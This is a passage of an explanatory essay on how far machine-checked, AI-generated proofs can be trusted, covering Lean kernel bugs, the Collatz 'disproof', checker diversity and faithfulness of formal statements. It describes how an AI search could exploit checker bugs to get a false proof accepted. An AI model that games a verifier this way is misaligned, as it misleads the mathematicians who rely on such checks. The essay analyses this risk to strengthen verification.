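*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the proof into three stages. The first uses number theory to set an upper limit on a weighted count of primes over certain ranges, which can start as far out as we like. In the second, a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would make the count exceed that limit in some of those ranges, so no such zero exists. Finally, the zeros the hypothesis concerns are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none can lie to the left of it.

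Almost all the difficulty is in the upper limit. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. The draft derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further claims, none of which it proves outright. Other projects have produced accounts of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, and Rubinstein has summarised the argument in 15 steps. AI systems did much of this writing, and as of 1 December no human had independently reviewed a full account, according to Root.cz.

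The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that the institute's rules require publication in an eligible outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. In early December the institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told BBC News that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The delay is not evidence against the machine checks, because the institute has not yet applied its own, slower test.

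### Fermat's Last Theorem as a comparison

Claude had a known human proof to follow when it formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The run lasted from 7 to 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 29,511 theorems in the result. The result has 13 million lines, of which about 2.5 million are automatically generated boilerplate. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

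Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's 1995 account of Wiles's proof. Anthropic's staff wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional advice about priorities. Many copies of Claude worked in parallel. Before some copies tried to prove an intermediate statement, others usually checked whether it was true, which caught several false ones early. The kernel would never have accepted a proof of a false statement, but without these checks Claude might have kept looking for one.

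An earlier attempt failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* attributes the later success to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others and which still need a proof. The run produced about six billion tokens (the fragments of text a language model writes), which would cost about $300,000 at the public price of a comparable model. Anthropic's actual cost is unknown.

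Buzzard, who has a £1 million grant to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code on a machine with 96 processor cores. He reported in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that this took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, and that Comparator then confirmed the result. The code covers prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation by other people deals with the smaller ones.

Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Wiles's proof, so he thinks mathematicians learn essentially nothing new about the theorem from the formalisation. But for the Riemann Hypothesis, the machine checks are nearly all the evidence.

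The success with Fermat shows that Claude can produce a correct formal proof of this size and that Lean can process one. It is much weaker evidence that the checkers would catch a false proof, because even a faulty checker might accept a proof of a true theorem. Lean had recently had soundness bugs, so Buzzard looked for signs that Claude had exploited one. He asked an AI agent to find every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. It returned about 100 lines. He inspected them himself and found that they only defined a convenient tactic.

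## Errors in proof checkers

The soundness bugs that worried Buzzard became known shortly before Claude started on Fermat's Last Theorem. The most instructive one involved the Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old. It concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Starting from 6, repeating the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 in this way.

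On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" in Lean, produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of the independent checker nanoda accepted it, but it was invalid. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained why in a postmortem, which skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

### Two unrelated bugs

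The kernel's bug concerned inductive types, which authors define by listing the ways to build their values. A natural number, for example, is either 0 or one more than another natural number. An inductive type is nested if its definition puts the new type inside another one, as with Tree here:

```
structure Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  value : α

inductive Tree where
  | leaf : Tree
  | node : Tagged 3 Tree → Tree
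```

Tagged is a box that holds one value and has a number as its tag. A tree is either a leaf or a node, and a node contains a box with tag 3 that holds another tree. To process this definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type, a version of Tagged specialized to trees. The auxiliary type has a field for the tree but does not record the tag, because the tag is a phantom parameter, which means that none of the box's fields mentions it.

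The 3 therefore disappeared before the kernel had checked it. An author could replace it with an expression that broke Lean's typing rules, and the kernel would not detect the error. The right expression could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement. Lean's ordinary front end does check the tag, so normal Lean code could not trigger the bug. Exploiting it took metaprogramming, which here means code that sends a definition directly to the kernel.

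Nanoda did check that position, but it had a different flaw. In Lean, an expression called a projection extracts one part of a structure, such as the first half of a pair, and records the name of the structure's type. The old version of nanoda never confirmed that this name was correct. Kumar's file contained an invalid expression that Lean's kernel did not check and that the old version of nanoda checked but accepted.

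On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False. In Lean, False is a statement that has no valid proof and from which every other statement follows. The short version showed that the fault had nothing to do with the Collatz conjecture and left the developers much less code to examine. They had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and the release notes of Lean (2026) give the same date for the corrected version. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, which was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported, so only users with the latest nanoda were protected.

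It is unclear how one file came to exploit both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that AI models had become good enough to find the kernel bug.

### How a search defeats two checkers

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1 invalid file in 100. If their errors are independent, both accept only 1 invalid file in 10,000. This is a good reason to run a second checker, as long as nobody chose the file based on how the checkers respond to it.

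The calculation no longer applies if someone generates many files and keeps any that pass both checkers. After 10,000 invalid files, the chance that at least one has passed is about 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. The reader sees only the file that passed, and running the same two checkers on it again provides no new evidence.

A search can be much faster if it can combine separate bugs in one file, as Kumar's disproof did. It would need about 100 attempts to get a false proof past the first checker and another 100 for the second, or about 200 in total instead of 10,000. A third checker would add only about 100 more.

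An AI system can carry out the same kind of search without anyone being dishonest, by rewriting a proof until the checkers accept it. The search may find a valid proof if the statement is true, but it can succeed on a false statement only by exploiting a bug. A checker that was unavailable during the search, such as one written or corrected years later, is therefore especially useful, because nobody could have selected the file to pass it.

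Checkers can also share errors because they share code or ideas. Lean4lean's treatment of inductive types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the same phantom-parameter bug. A file that exploited this bug in the official kernel could also pass lean4lean without any additions.

The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, provides some evidence that different checkers' errors cluster. Its table of 28 November 2026 lists 36 entries and a test suite of 97 invalid and 150 valid files with known verdicts. Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid files. The other nine accepted invalid files 29 times in total, less than 1% of all verdicts on invalid files. Yet six of the nine accepted the same invalid file, which would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent. Two of the six are variants of one program, and another two appear to be related. These rates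 are a poor guide to errors on ordinary proofs, because people choose the invalid files specifically to expose errors.

One of those six entries is a checker written entirely by AI agents. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but the checker accepted two invalid files.

### Faults outside the kernel

A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious metaprogram could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only by running in the same process as the kernel, with access to its memory. According to the release notes of Lean (2026), such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Anyone who used Comparator as recommended was safe from this bug, because Comparator checks exported data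 separately. The Collatz bug was more serious because its invalid definition remained in the exported data, and the official kernel could wrongly accept it there too.

AI systems were now finding faults that years of normal use had not exposed. Tristan Stérin led an AI bug hunt in proof assistants the same year. The August release notes of Lean (2026) list twelve changes to harden or correct the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness problems, and a sixth fixes a possible one. Only two of these problems affected Comparator users: the phantom-parameter bug, and one in which the kernel failed to recognise some unusual ways of writing Prop, the type of all statements. According to the notes, also running an external checker such as nanoda would protect against bugs of this kind.

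Trail of Bits found another kind of problem while using GPT-5.6 to test a new method of code review. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a proof short enough to fit in a screenshot, with the marks that Lean's editor uses for a successful check. The proof exploits a mismatch between two versions of a function that extracts part of a text. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gives empty text, but the compiled version, which runs as machine code for speed, returned the entire original text. Using both versions on the same slice let the proof show that empty text equals non-empty text, a contradiction from which any statement follows, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

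The kernel worked correctly in this case. Lean's native_decide tactic runs compiled code and assumes that the result is correct. This saves time on long calculations but adds an axiom to the proof. The command that lists a theorem's axioms showed this one alongside the three standard ones, so anyone who looked at the list could see that the proof relied on the compiler. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

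A result that depends on compiled code, such as Szeider's theorem about the empty hexagon, is less well verified than one the kernel has checked step by step.

Malicious code can also deceive users while a proof is being built, even if the kernel has no bugs. In a discussion of misleading Lean files, Rute (2025) asked for a tool that would make the kind of comparison Comparator now makes, and wanted developers to treat any failure of it as urgently as a kernel bug. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes a tool for this purpose, which guards against extra axioms, faulty tactics and code that manipulates Lean's record of what it has proved. A marketplace that automatically pays bounties for theorems uses this tool, so someone could make money by deceiving it.

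The faults differ in how a user can catch them:

| Fault | Example | Best protection |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel accepts an invalid proof | The Collatz "disproof" | Other kernels, kept up to date |
| Compiled code disagrees with its logical definition | The short "Fermat" proof | Checking the list of axioms |
| Code run during the build interferes with the check | Hulin's bug | Checking an exported file in a separate process |

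None of these protections replaces the others. An export cannot run code, but it can contain an invalid definition that a faulty kernel accepts. Users still need Comparator to check the statements.

### What a verified checker still assumes

*Lean4Lean* (2024), which introduced the checker of that name, warns against relying on writing a better kernel in response to a kernel bug, since people who rewrite a program will make new mistakes. It recommends a process that prevents or corrects mistakes. Mario Carneiro had given a soundness proof for an earlier version of Lean in 2019, but it no longer directly applied to Lean 4, partly because Lean 4 handled nested inductive types in its kernel. The same feature led to the Collatz bug two years after the paper's warning.

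One such process is a formal soundness proof, which shows that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the theorem is true in a well-understood mathematical model. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL, 2026) reported in January that nobody had yet formalised the soundness proof for Lean's logic. By November, con-leche and con-ron, two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, had soundness proofs relative to set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A bug like the phantom-parameter one should be impossible in such a checker, because its developers could not complete the soundness proof without dealing with the unchecked expression.

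The qualification "relative to set theory" is needed because a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency, as Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A proof that a full Lean checker never accepts False must therefore assume something that Lean cannot prove. The usual assumption is that standard set theory remains consistent after adding some extremely large infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro connected Lean's logic to this theory. Most mathematicians would find that assumption easier to accept than the claim that a large program has no bugs.

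Other assumptions are more practical. Someone has to read the formal statement of soundness and confirm that it describes Lean's actual rules. A checker has to accept the soundness proof, and if that proof is in Lean, the same kernel bugs it is meant to rule out could affect it. Running several checkers makes this less worrying. The arena has a 669-megabyte test file called con-leche, apparently an export of the project of that name. The official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and con-leche itself all accept the file.

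The proof is also about the checker's logical definition, not the compiled code that the computer runs. Con-leche is written in Lean, so a mismatch like the one Trail of Bits found could in principle make the running program behave differently from the verified one. Con-ron is written in Rust, so it depends on Rust's compiler instead. Both need the operating system and hardware to work correctly.

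A sound checker may still fail to accept some valid proofs. In the arena, con-leche and con-ron gave no wrong verdicts, but each declined nine of the 247 files with known verdicts because they don't support every feature of Lean. Declining a proof wastes some of the user's time, but it is safer than wrongly accepting one, which may mislead people for years.

### Thompson's compiler and the sceptics

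Critics of computer-checked mathematics see these assumptions as an endless chain. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that formal verification could not replace people reading and criticising proofs. After OpenAI's large release of manuscripts, DeMillo and Lipton renewed the argument in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), asking who checks the checker. They object to the claim on Lean's home page that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". The July bugs show that this claim is too strong.

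A compiler could corrupt Lean's kernel so that it accepts one particular false theorem, even if the kernel's source code is flawless. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this kind of attack in a lecture published in 1984. His compiler adds a back door whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. When it compiles a clean copy of its own source code, the new compiler carries out the same attack and passes it on in the same way. An attacker can then delete every trace of the attack from the source code, and nobody who reads that code will find it.

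Thompson's argument is correct about any single chain of tools, but it is much weaker against a proof that people can check in many different ways. Lean's official kernel is written in C++, and the arena also lists checkers in Rust, Haskell, C#, Java, Fortran and COBOL. Another checker, con-agua, is written directly in assembly language, so it doesn't depend on a compiler for a high-level language. It accepted none of the invalid files either. To get a false theorem past all these checkers, an attacker would have to corrupt many unrelated compilers, and each corrupted compiler would have to recognise a differently written checker. People can also run the checkers on different operating systems and processors. Cake_lpr, the verified checker for solver logs, shows that a checker's correctness proof can cover its machine code as well.

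This does not provide absolute certainty, but a sceptic would have to believe that errors in every layer lead to the same false verdict, even after someone replaces the layers. That is easy to imagine when checkers share code or a misunderstanding of Lean's rules. The arena started with a handful of checkers, and Breitner (2026) counted five in February. Many of the newer ones may have similar origins. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker written from scratch in Rust and specifically says that it is not a fork of nanoda. The number of checkers that agree is therefore a poor measure of confidence without some knowledge of how people wrote them.

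DeMillo and Lipton also overstate what the Collatz case showed. They attribute nanoda's failure to blind spots it shared with Lean's kernel, but the postmortem found two unrelated bugs, one of which already had a fix. They also include the AI model's reasoning among the things a mathematician must trust, although a kernel checks a proof the same way regardless of how it was found.

Their concern about shared libraries is harder to dismiss. If a false theorem entered Mathlib, it could be used to prove any statement, and an AI system might find such a proof without anybody noticing. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse" and argue that the large number of machine-written proofs makes it more likely. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of Isabelle, notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants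 too, so moving to another system would not remove the risk.

However, the damage would be easier to repair than in ordinary mathematics. After correcting a kernel, its developers can run the whole library through it again, and any proof that relied on the bug will fail. Checking Mathlib takes the official kernel about 34 minutes of processor time in the arena, and the fastest checker about one minute. The corrected kernel accepts the arena's copy of Mathlib, so nothing in that copy depended on the phantom-parameter bug. Proofs written in prose cannot be rechecked this way, and an error in one paper may spread to hundreds of others before anybody finds it. Rechecking cannot expose the effects of a bug that the new checker shares, so a bug common to all the checkers would remain hidden.

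## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The Collatz "disproof" of July 2026 needed a bug in Lean's kernel. A slip in the statement could have made a disproof possible without any bug. Here is the conjecture in Lean with such a slip:

```
def step (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz : ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k : Nat, step^[k] n = 1
```

The definition gives one step of the Collatz procedure, and the theorem states that every natural number n reaches 1 after some number k of steps. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and half of 0 is 0, so a run from 0 never reaches 1. The statement is therefore false, and a flawless kernel would accept a short proof of its negation while the real conjecture remained open. Requiring n to be greater than 0 fixes the statement.

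Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, asked other Lean users about a claimed proof that made this mistake. One of them noticed the missing condition within six minutes. (The file did not compile either. It had 32 errors, and an early step needed 2 to be at most 3/2.)

Such slips are common. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, cite an audit that found that only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their sources. 梦晨 (2026), in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关*, reports that a second audit, of five widely used collections of Lean problems, produced 4,833 findings, including false statements and empty theorems. These rates don't apply to a statement that many experts have read, such as Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis, but most formal statements have had far fewer readers.

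### How statements go wrong

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, list six ways in which a formal statement can fail to match the question behind it. One is to put "for every" and "there is" in the wrong order. Every person has a birthday, but there is no birthday that every person has. Their example comes from Flyspeck, Hales's project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales's book for the project bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r:

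density ≤ π/√18 + c/r

In 2017 N. Scharf pointed out that Hales's version allows the constant c to be different for each packing. Kallel and El Louadi take the intended claim to be that one c works for all packings. That claim is stronger, because it would give a single radius beyond which every packing has a density below 0.75 (π/√18 is about 0.7405). But the Kepler conjecture considers one packing at a time as the radius r grows without limit, and c/r then shrinks to 0 whatever c is. Either version therefore implies the conjecture, so the example is less serious than they suggest.

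An author can also replace the question with one that is easier to formalise. Density in all of space is a limit, so Flyspeck formalised a bound for finite containers, with an error term that becomes negligible as the container grows. Hales was open about this. The usual conjecture follows by taking the limit, but that step is outside the formal proof, so a reader has to check it by hand.

Sometimes the formal statement covers fewer cases than the prose. OpenAI claimed in a manuscript that every method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices needs a number of steps that grows roughly like n^2.25 or faster. According to Mediafax, OpenAI's documentation notes that the Lean proof covers only methods that never divide. A faster method that used division would therefore not contradict the Lean theorem. The gap may be easy to close, because Volker Strassen proved in 1973 that, for the real numbers and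 other infinite number systems, division cannot reduce the number of multiplications this problem needs. Somebody still has to check that Strassen's theorem fits the manuscript's definitions, and to deal with finite number systems separately.

Theorems about algorithms can also go wrong in how they define a computer. One of OpenAI's Lean theorems is about the closest vector problem, the problem of finding the point of a regular grid in many dimensions that is nearest to a given point. Some modern encryption relies on this being hard. The file containing the statement defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the class NP. A careless definition might count every multiplication as one step, however long the numbers are. Squaring the number 2 fifty times would then take fifty steps, although the result has more than a quadrillion binary digits. Problems that no real computer could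 solve would count as easy, and a theorem about which problems are hard would no longer mean much. OpenAI's machines avoid this error by working on single bits, but a reader still has to check the other definitions.

### OpenAI's ten results of August 2026

The closest vector theorem was one of ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026, on subjects ranging from sphere packing to quantum information. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then produced a Lean proof of each result. The Lean proofs contain no "sorry" and use only the three standard axioms. OpenAI put the statements in separate files so anyone could run Comparator.

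Kallel and El Louadi measured the proofs at 20.6 megabytes and the statements at 55.6 kilobytes, so a person who trusts the kernel needs to read about a quarter of one per cent of the material. The statement for a result on Connes's rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

But the right reader is hard to find. The statement files contain 218 definitions of their own, supporting 38 theorems, with as few as 3 in the file on Ramsey numbers and as many as 60 in the one on spherical codes. Many people have read and used Mathlib's definitions, but nobody has yet tested a new definition this way, so someone has to compare each one with its standard meaning. Judging the 22 definitions in the Connes file takes a specialist in that field who also reads Lean and is willing to spend days on another organisation's claim. Byte counts don't measure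 this difficulty, as Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, and neither does the number of definitions, since some are trivial. OpenAI probably couldn't have avoided all 218, because Mathlib lacks many notions from current research.

OpenAI's metadata lists the review status of the whole collection as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi take this as a record that no human expert had checked the statements, though they accept that somebody at OpenAI may have read them without recording it. They also point out that a referee who read a proof line by line had to understand the objects in it, and so checked the statement along the way. When the kernel checks the proof instead, somebody has to read the statement as a separate task, and there is little reward for doing so.

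### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Nobody did that reading promptly for one of the ten results, and an argument followed. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and reversed, such as the four rotations of a square. Every group has a von Neumann algebra, built from weighted sums of the group's operations. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, a rectangle has four symmetries: two flips, a half turn, and doing nothing. Doing any of these twice returns the rectangle to its starting position, but a square needs four quarter turns to return to its own. The two groups are different, yet both algebras amount to four separate copies of the complex numbers.

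Around 1980 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to a countable group that has both the ICC property and Kazhdan's property (T). ICC ("infinite conjugacy classes") means that the group is infinite and that every element x, except the operation that does nothing, gives infinitely many different elements gxg⁻¹ as g runs through the group. Property (T), a kind of rigidity, means roughly that if the group acts by rotations and reflections on a Hilbert space (a version of ordinary space that can have infinitely many dimensions) and almost fixes some direction, then it fixes some direction exactly.

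OpenAI's theorem is that infinitely many different groups have both properties and the same algebra. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, explains that the two groups in the basic pair differ in the same way as the square and the rectangle. One group has elements that return to the start only after four repetitions, and the other has none.

Within a day, J. L. Nielsen published a critique. 梦晨 reported that Nielsen had traced the 37,000 lines of Lean and concluded that one of the groups has neither property. Nielsen gives three possible explanations for how Lean could have accepted the proof. The formal definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's. The proof might cover only part of the group, with the result wrongly credited to the whole. Or the group in the code might not be the one OpenAI's paper describes.

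Of these explanations, only the first could undermine the theorem, and anyone who knows the subject can check that explanation by reading the definition. The kernel rules out the second, unless it has a bug, because it does not accept a lemma about one group in place of a lemma about another. The third would be a fault in the paper, but the formal theorem states only that suitable groups exist, so any groups that satisfy its conditions are enough.

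Kallel and El Louadi disagree. They treat the dispute as a sixth kind of mismatch, in which the constructed object satisfies the formal condition but its relation to the intended object is in doubt. They hold that reading the statement cannot settle the dispute. That would be right for a theorem about a particular group that people already cared about, but it seems wrong for a claim that some group exists.

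They did read the statement themselves, and found that it includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They were less sure about property (T). Lean sorts types into levels called universes, and the definition considers only Hilbert spaces at the same level as the group. This restriction is probably harmless. If a countable group almost fixes certain directions in a much larger space, we can choose countably many of those directions and apply every element of the group to each. The results span a space small enough to have a copy at the lowest level, so the definition covers it.

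Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean, where they compiled. If Nielsen's proofs and OpenAI's machine-checked proof were about the same group and used the same definition, combining them would prove False, and Lean itself would be broken. Nielsen's proofs are much more likely to be about a different group. The critique would be decisive if it used OpenAI's own definitions of the group and the property, but nobody appears to have reported such a contradiction.

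A mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and other commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique has not been withdrawn. On 13 September, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the abstract of what appears to be the critique's seventeenth version, which still called the disproof invalid and the conjecture open.

Connes's conjecture is very probably false, whoever is right about OpenAI's code. Zhou had drafted a separate counterexample by 27 July, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses the same general idea but a different construction, and Zhou checked the argument personally and checked parts of it in Lean. Kallel and El Louadi count at least three independent machine-generated counterexamples. OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family has less support, since Zhou gives only one pair. MathWorld, a mathematical encyclopedia, already includes the infinite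 family, but an entry there is not an independent check.

### What a second audit found

Kallel and El Louadi wrote at the end of August and took no position on the mathematics. Two weeks later, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) gave a more favourable picture in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*. They examined 18 assessments covering all ten chapters of OpenAI's paper and found no confirmed error in a main result. The only assessment of the Connes chapter judged the construction sound.

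This is useful evidence, but it does not fill the gap left by the "agent-reviewed" label. Most of the assessments focus on the paper, and only some compare it with the Lean statements. Their depth also varies. One reviewer of the chapter on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which concerns the volume of certain convex shapes, wanted major revisions because several steps were too compressed to check. Sienicki and Sienicki, who organised the reviews and wrote some of them, state that they are not independent.

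For the closest vector problem, OpenAI showed that it is hard even to find a grid point whose distance from a given target is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible. A later preprint by Z. Song claims the same for a much larger factor, close to n^(1/8). If that proof is right and uses the usual definition of hardness, it implies OpenAI's conclusion without relying on the custom Turing machines.

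The audit also describes an early review of the chapter on quantum games that wrongly reported a lemma's condition as backwards. The lemma required a certain probability of failure to be large, and the paper marked failure with a bar over the symbol for success. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the objection was plausible for the formula the reviewer saw. The reviewers withdrew it. People who compare a Lean statement with a paper should therefore work from the typeset page.

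### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the main statement is right, the Lean proof may not be a translation of the proof in the paper. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, and asked for the proof in Lean. The wrong proof used the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. The chatbot found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that the Lean version compiled might conclude that the wrong proof was right.

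They then examined a much larger case, a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI released the proof in September 2026 and claims it shows that a flow can start out smooth and break down after a finite time. OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof, and Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the two differ.

In one estimate, for undoing a differentiation, the paper's version requires m + 4 derivatives of the original function to control m derivatives of the result, but the closest Lean theorem requires m + 5. Both proofs split the function into waves whose frequencies are pairs of integers, then add up a bound for each wave. With four extra derivatives, a wave of frequency k contributes at most about 1/|k|³. The number of frequencies of size about n grows in proportion to n, so together they contribute at most about n × 1/n³ = 1/n²,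 and the sum over all n is finite. The Lean proof uses the bound 1/|k|⁴, which also gives a finite sum but requires one more derivative.

The other difference is in a step of the proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the Lean proof uses different inequalities to get it.

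Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the theorem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The difference between the paper and the Lean code doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether such a flow exists, but it does matter to a mathematician who uses the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere, because the Lean theorems that Bastounis and colleagues examined do not support that estimate. It also matters to anyone who hopes to learn the argument by reading the paper alongside the code.

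### Fetzer's argument

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued that no proof about a program can guarantee how a physical computer will behave, since a proof relates formal objects only to each other. Kallel and El Louadi apply the argument to mathematical statements. Suppose we want a machine to check that a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. The machine can compare only formal objects, so we have to give it a formal version of Q, S′. But then we need to check that S′ means the same as Q, which is the problem we started with. However many times we repeat this, at some point a person has to judge that a formal text means what people had in mind.

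Bastounis and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem. Such results are about all possible inputs, so a specialist may still be able to settle what 223 particular lines mean, just as programmers often prove that a particular program stops.

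Fetzer seems right that no tool can certify that a statement captures an idea that exists only in people's heads and in prose. But the same is true of ordinary mathematics, where a student also has to judge what a textbook definition means, usually by trying it on examples. Tools can still find mistakes. A program that tried the faulty Collatz statement on 0, 1 and 2 would find the problem at once, without any formal account of what Collatz meant.

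### Ways to test a statement

The most effective precaution is to build the statement from definitions that many people already use. Problems on Lean's leaderboard for AI formalisation rely mostly on Mathlib's definitions, with perhaps a page of additions, and reviewers examine new problems before adding them. In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a discussion begun by Rute (2025), Joseph Myers pointed out that a public collection of formal conjectures still needed over 4,000 lines of supporting material missing from Mathlib. Yaël Dillies replied that Google DeepMind was in effect paying for work on this.

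A new definition becomes more trustworthy when people use it to prove facts they already know to be true. For example, if the ICC property is defined only by a condition on elements other than the identity, a group with a single element has the property, because it has no other elements to test. This case shows why the standard definition also requires the group to be infinite. For property (T), one good test is to prove that every finite group has it, which rules out a definition that nothing satisfies. Another is to prove that the integers under addition do not have it, which rules out a definition that everything satisfies.

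An even better check is to prove that the definition is equivalent to one that looks quite different. Delorme and Guichardet proved that a countable group has property (T) exactly when every action of a certain kind on a Hilbert space has a fixed point. If somebody proved this in Lean for OpenAI's definition, a mistake could survive only if both versions contained matching errors. The volunteers who derived Robin's inequality from the Riemann proof used the same idea.

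Two people can also formalise the same question separately and then try to prove in Lean that their statements are equivalent, as with Fetzer's S and S′. A human must still judge whether the statements say what was meant, but the check misses an error only if both people make it. If they can't prove the equivalence, they can look for an error where the statements differ. The method is weaker when both versions come from the same AI model, which may misread the question in the same way twice.

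Prove2Me, the platform that Claude used to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, lets people who cannot read Lean check what a formal statement says. One AI agent drafts the statement in Lean. A second agent sees only the Lean code, without the source, and translates it back into ordinary mathematics. A person then compares the translation with the original and has to confirm each statement individually. In an example from Chen and colleagues about products of whole numbers, the second agent pointed out that the statement also covered n = 0 and that a division in it could not have 0 as its denominator. The denominator is worth checking because Lean gives division by 0 a value instead of reporting an error.

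Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation back into ordinary mathematics may also be unfaithful. They are right, and this would be a serious problem if the translation were the only evidence. But the procedure misses an error only if the second agent misreads the code in a way that happens to restore the original meaning, or if the person overlooks a difference between two passages of ordinary mathematics. Either can happen, but reading the translation is still far better than not reading the statement at all.

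All these methods are easier to use when the formal statements are in their own short files, as OpenAI's were. Prove2Me further limits the reading by fixing in advance which statements people must check: the main theorem, the definitions it uses, and the main steps of the proof. Agents can then add thousands of smaller lemmas that nobody has to read.

This works best for famous problems, because everybody knows the statement and many people want to check it. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow thought it much harder to handle an ordinary lemma that a preprint's author says Lean has confirmed. He expected the average referee to struggle to establish that the formal and informal statements match, even with the author's help. Elliot Glazer added that the best advice was probably to consult a Lean expert.

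## Checking proofs written only in prose

A referee may struggle to match a Lean statement to a paper, but can rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof. Many machine-written proofs have no formal version, so someone has to judge the argument as well.

Checking a proof written only in prose can go well. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles with sides of length one and a side in common. For large n, the best arrangements anyone knew came from grids, and their number of pairs grew only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs is at most n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

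In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof that an unreleased model had found. It shows that for some fixed ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+ε) pairs. The Jacobian counterexample can be checked by substituting a few numbers, but this result can't, because it is a claim about infinitely many sets. Mathematicians had to follow the proof, which they rewrote and confirmed. The announcement came with a companion paper of remarks by nine mathematicians, according to *“there's this like massive exogenous force” haunting mathematics*. By August, OpenAI reported that the disproof had inspired further work in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

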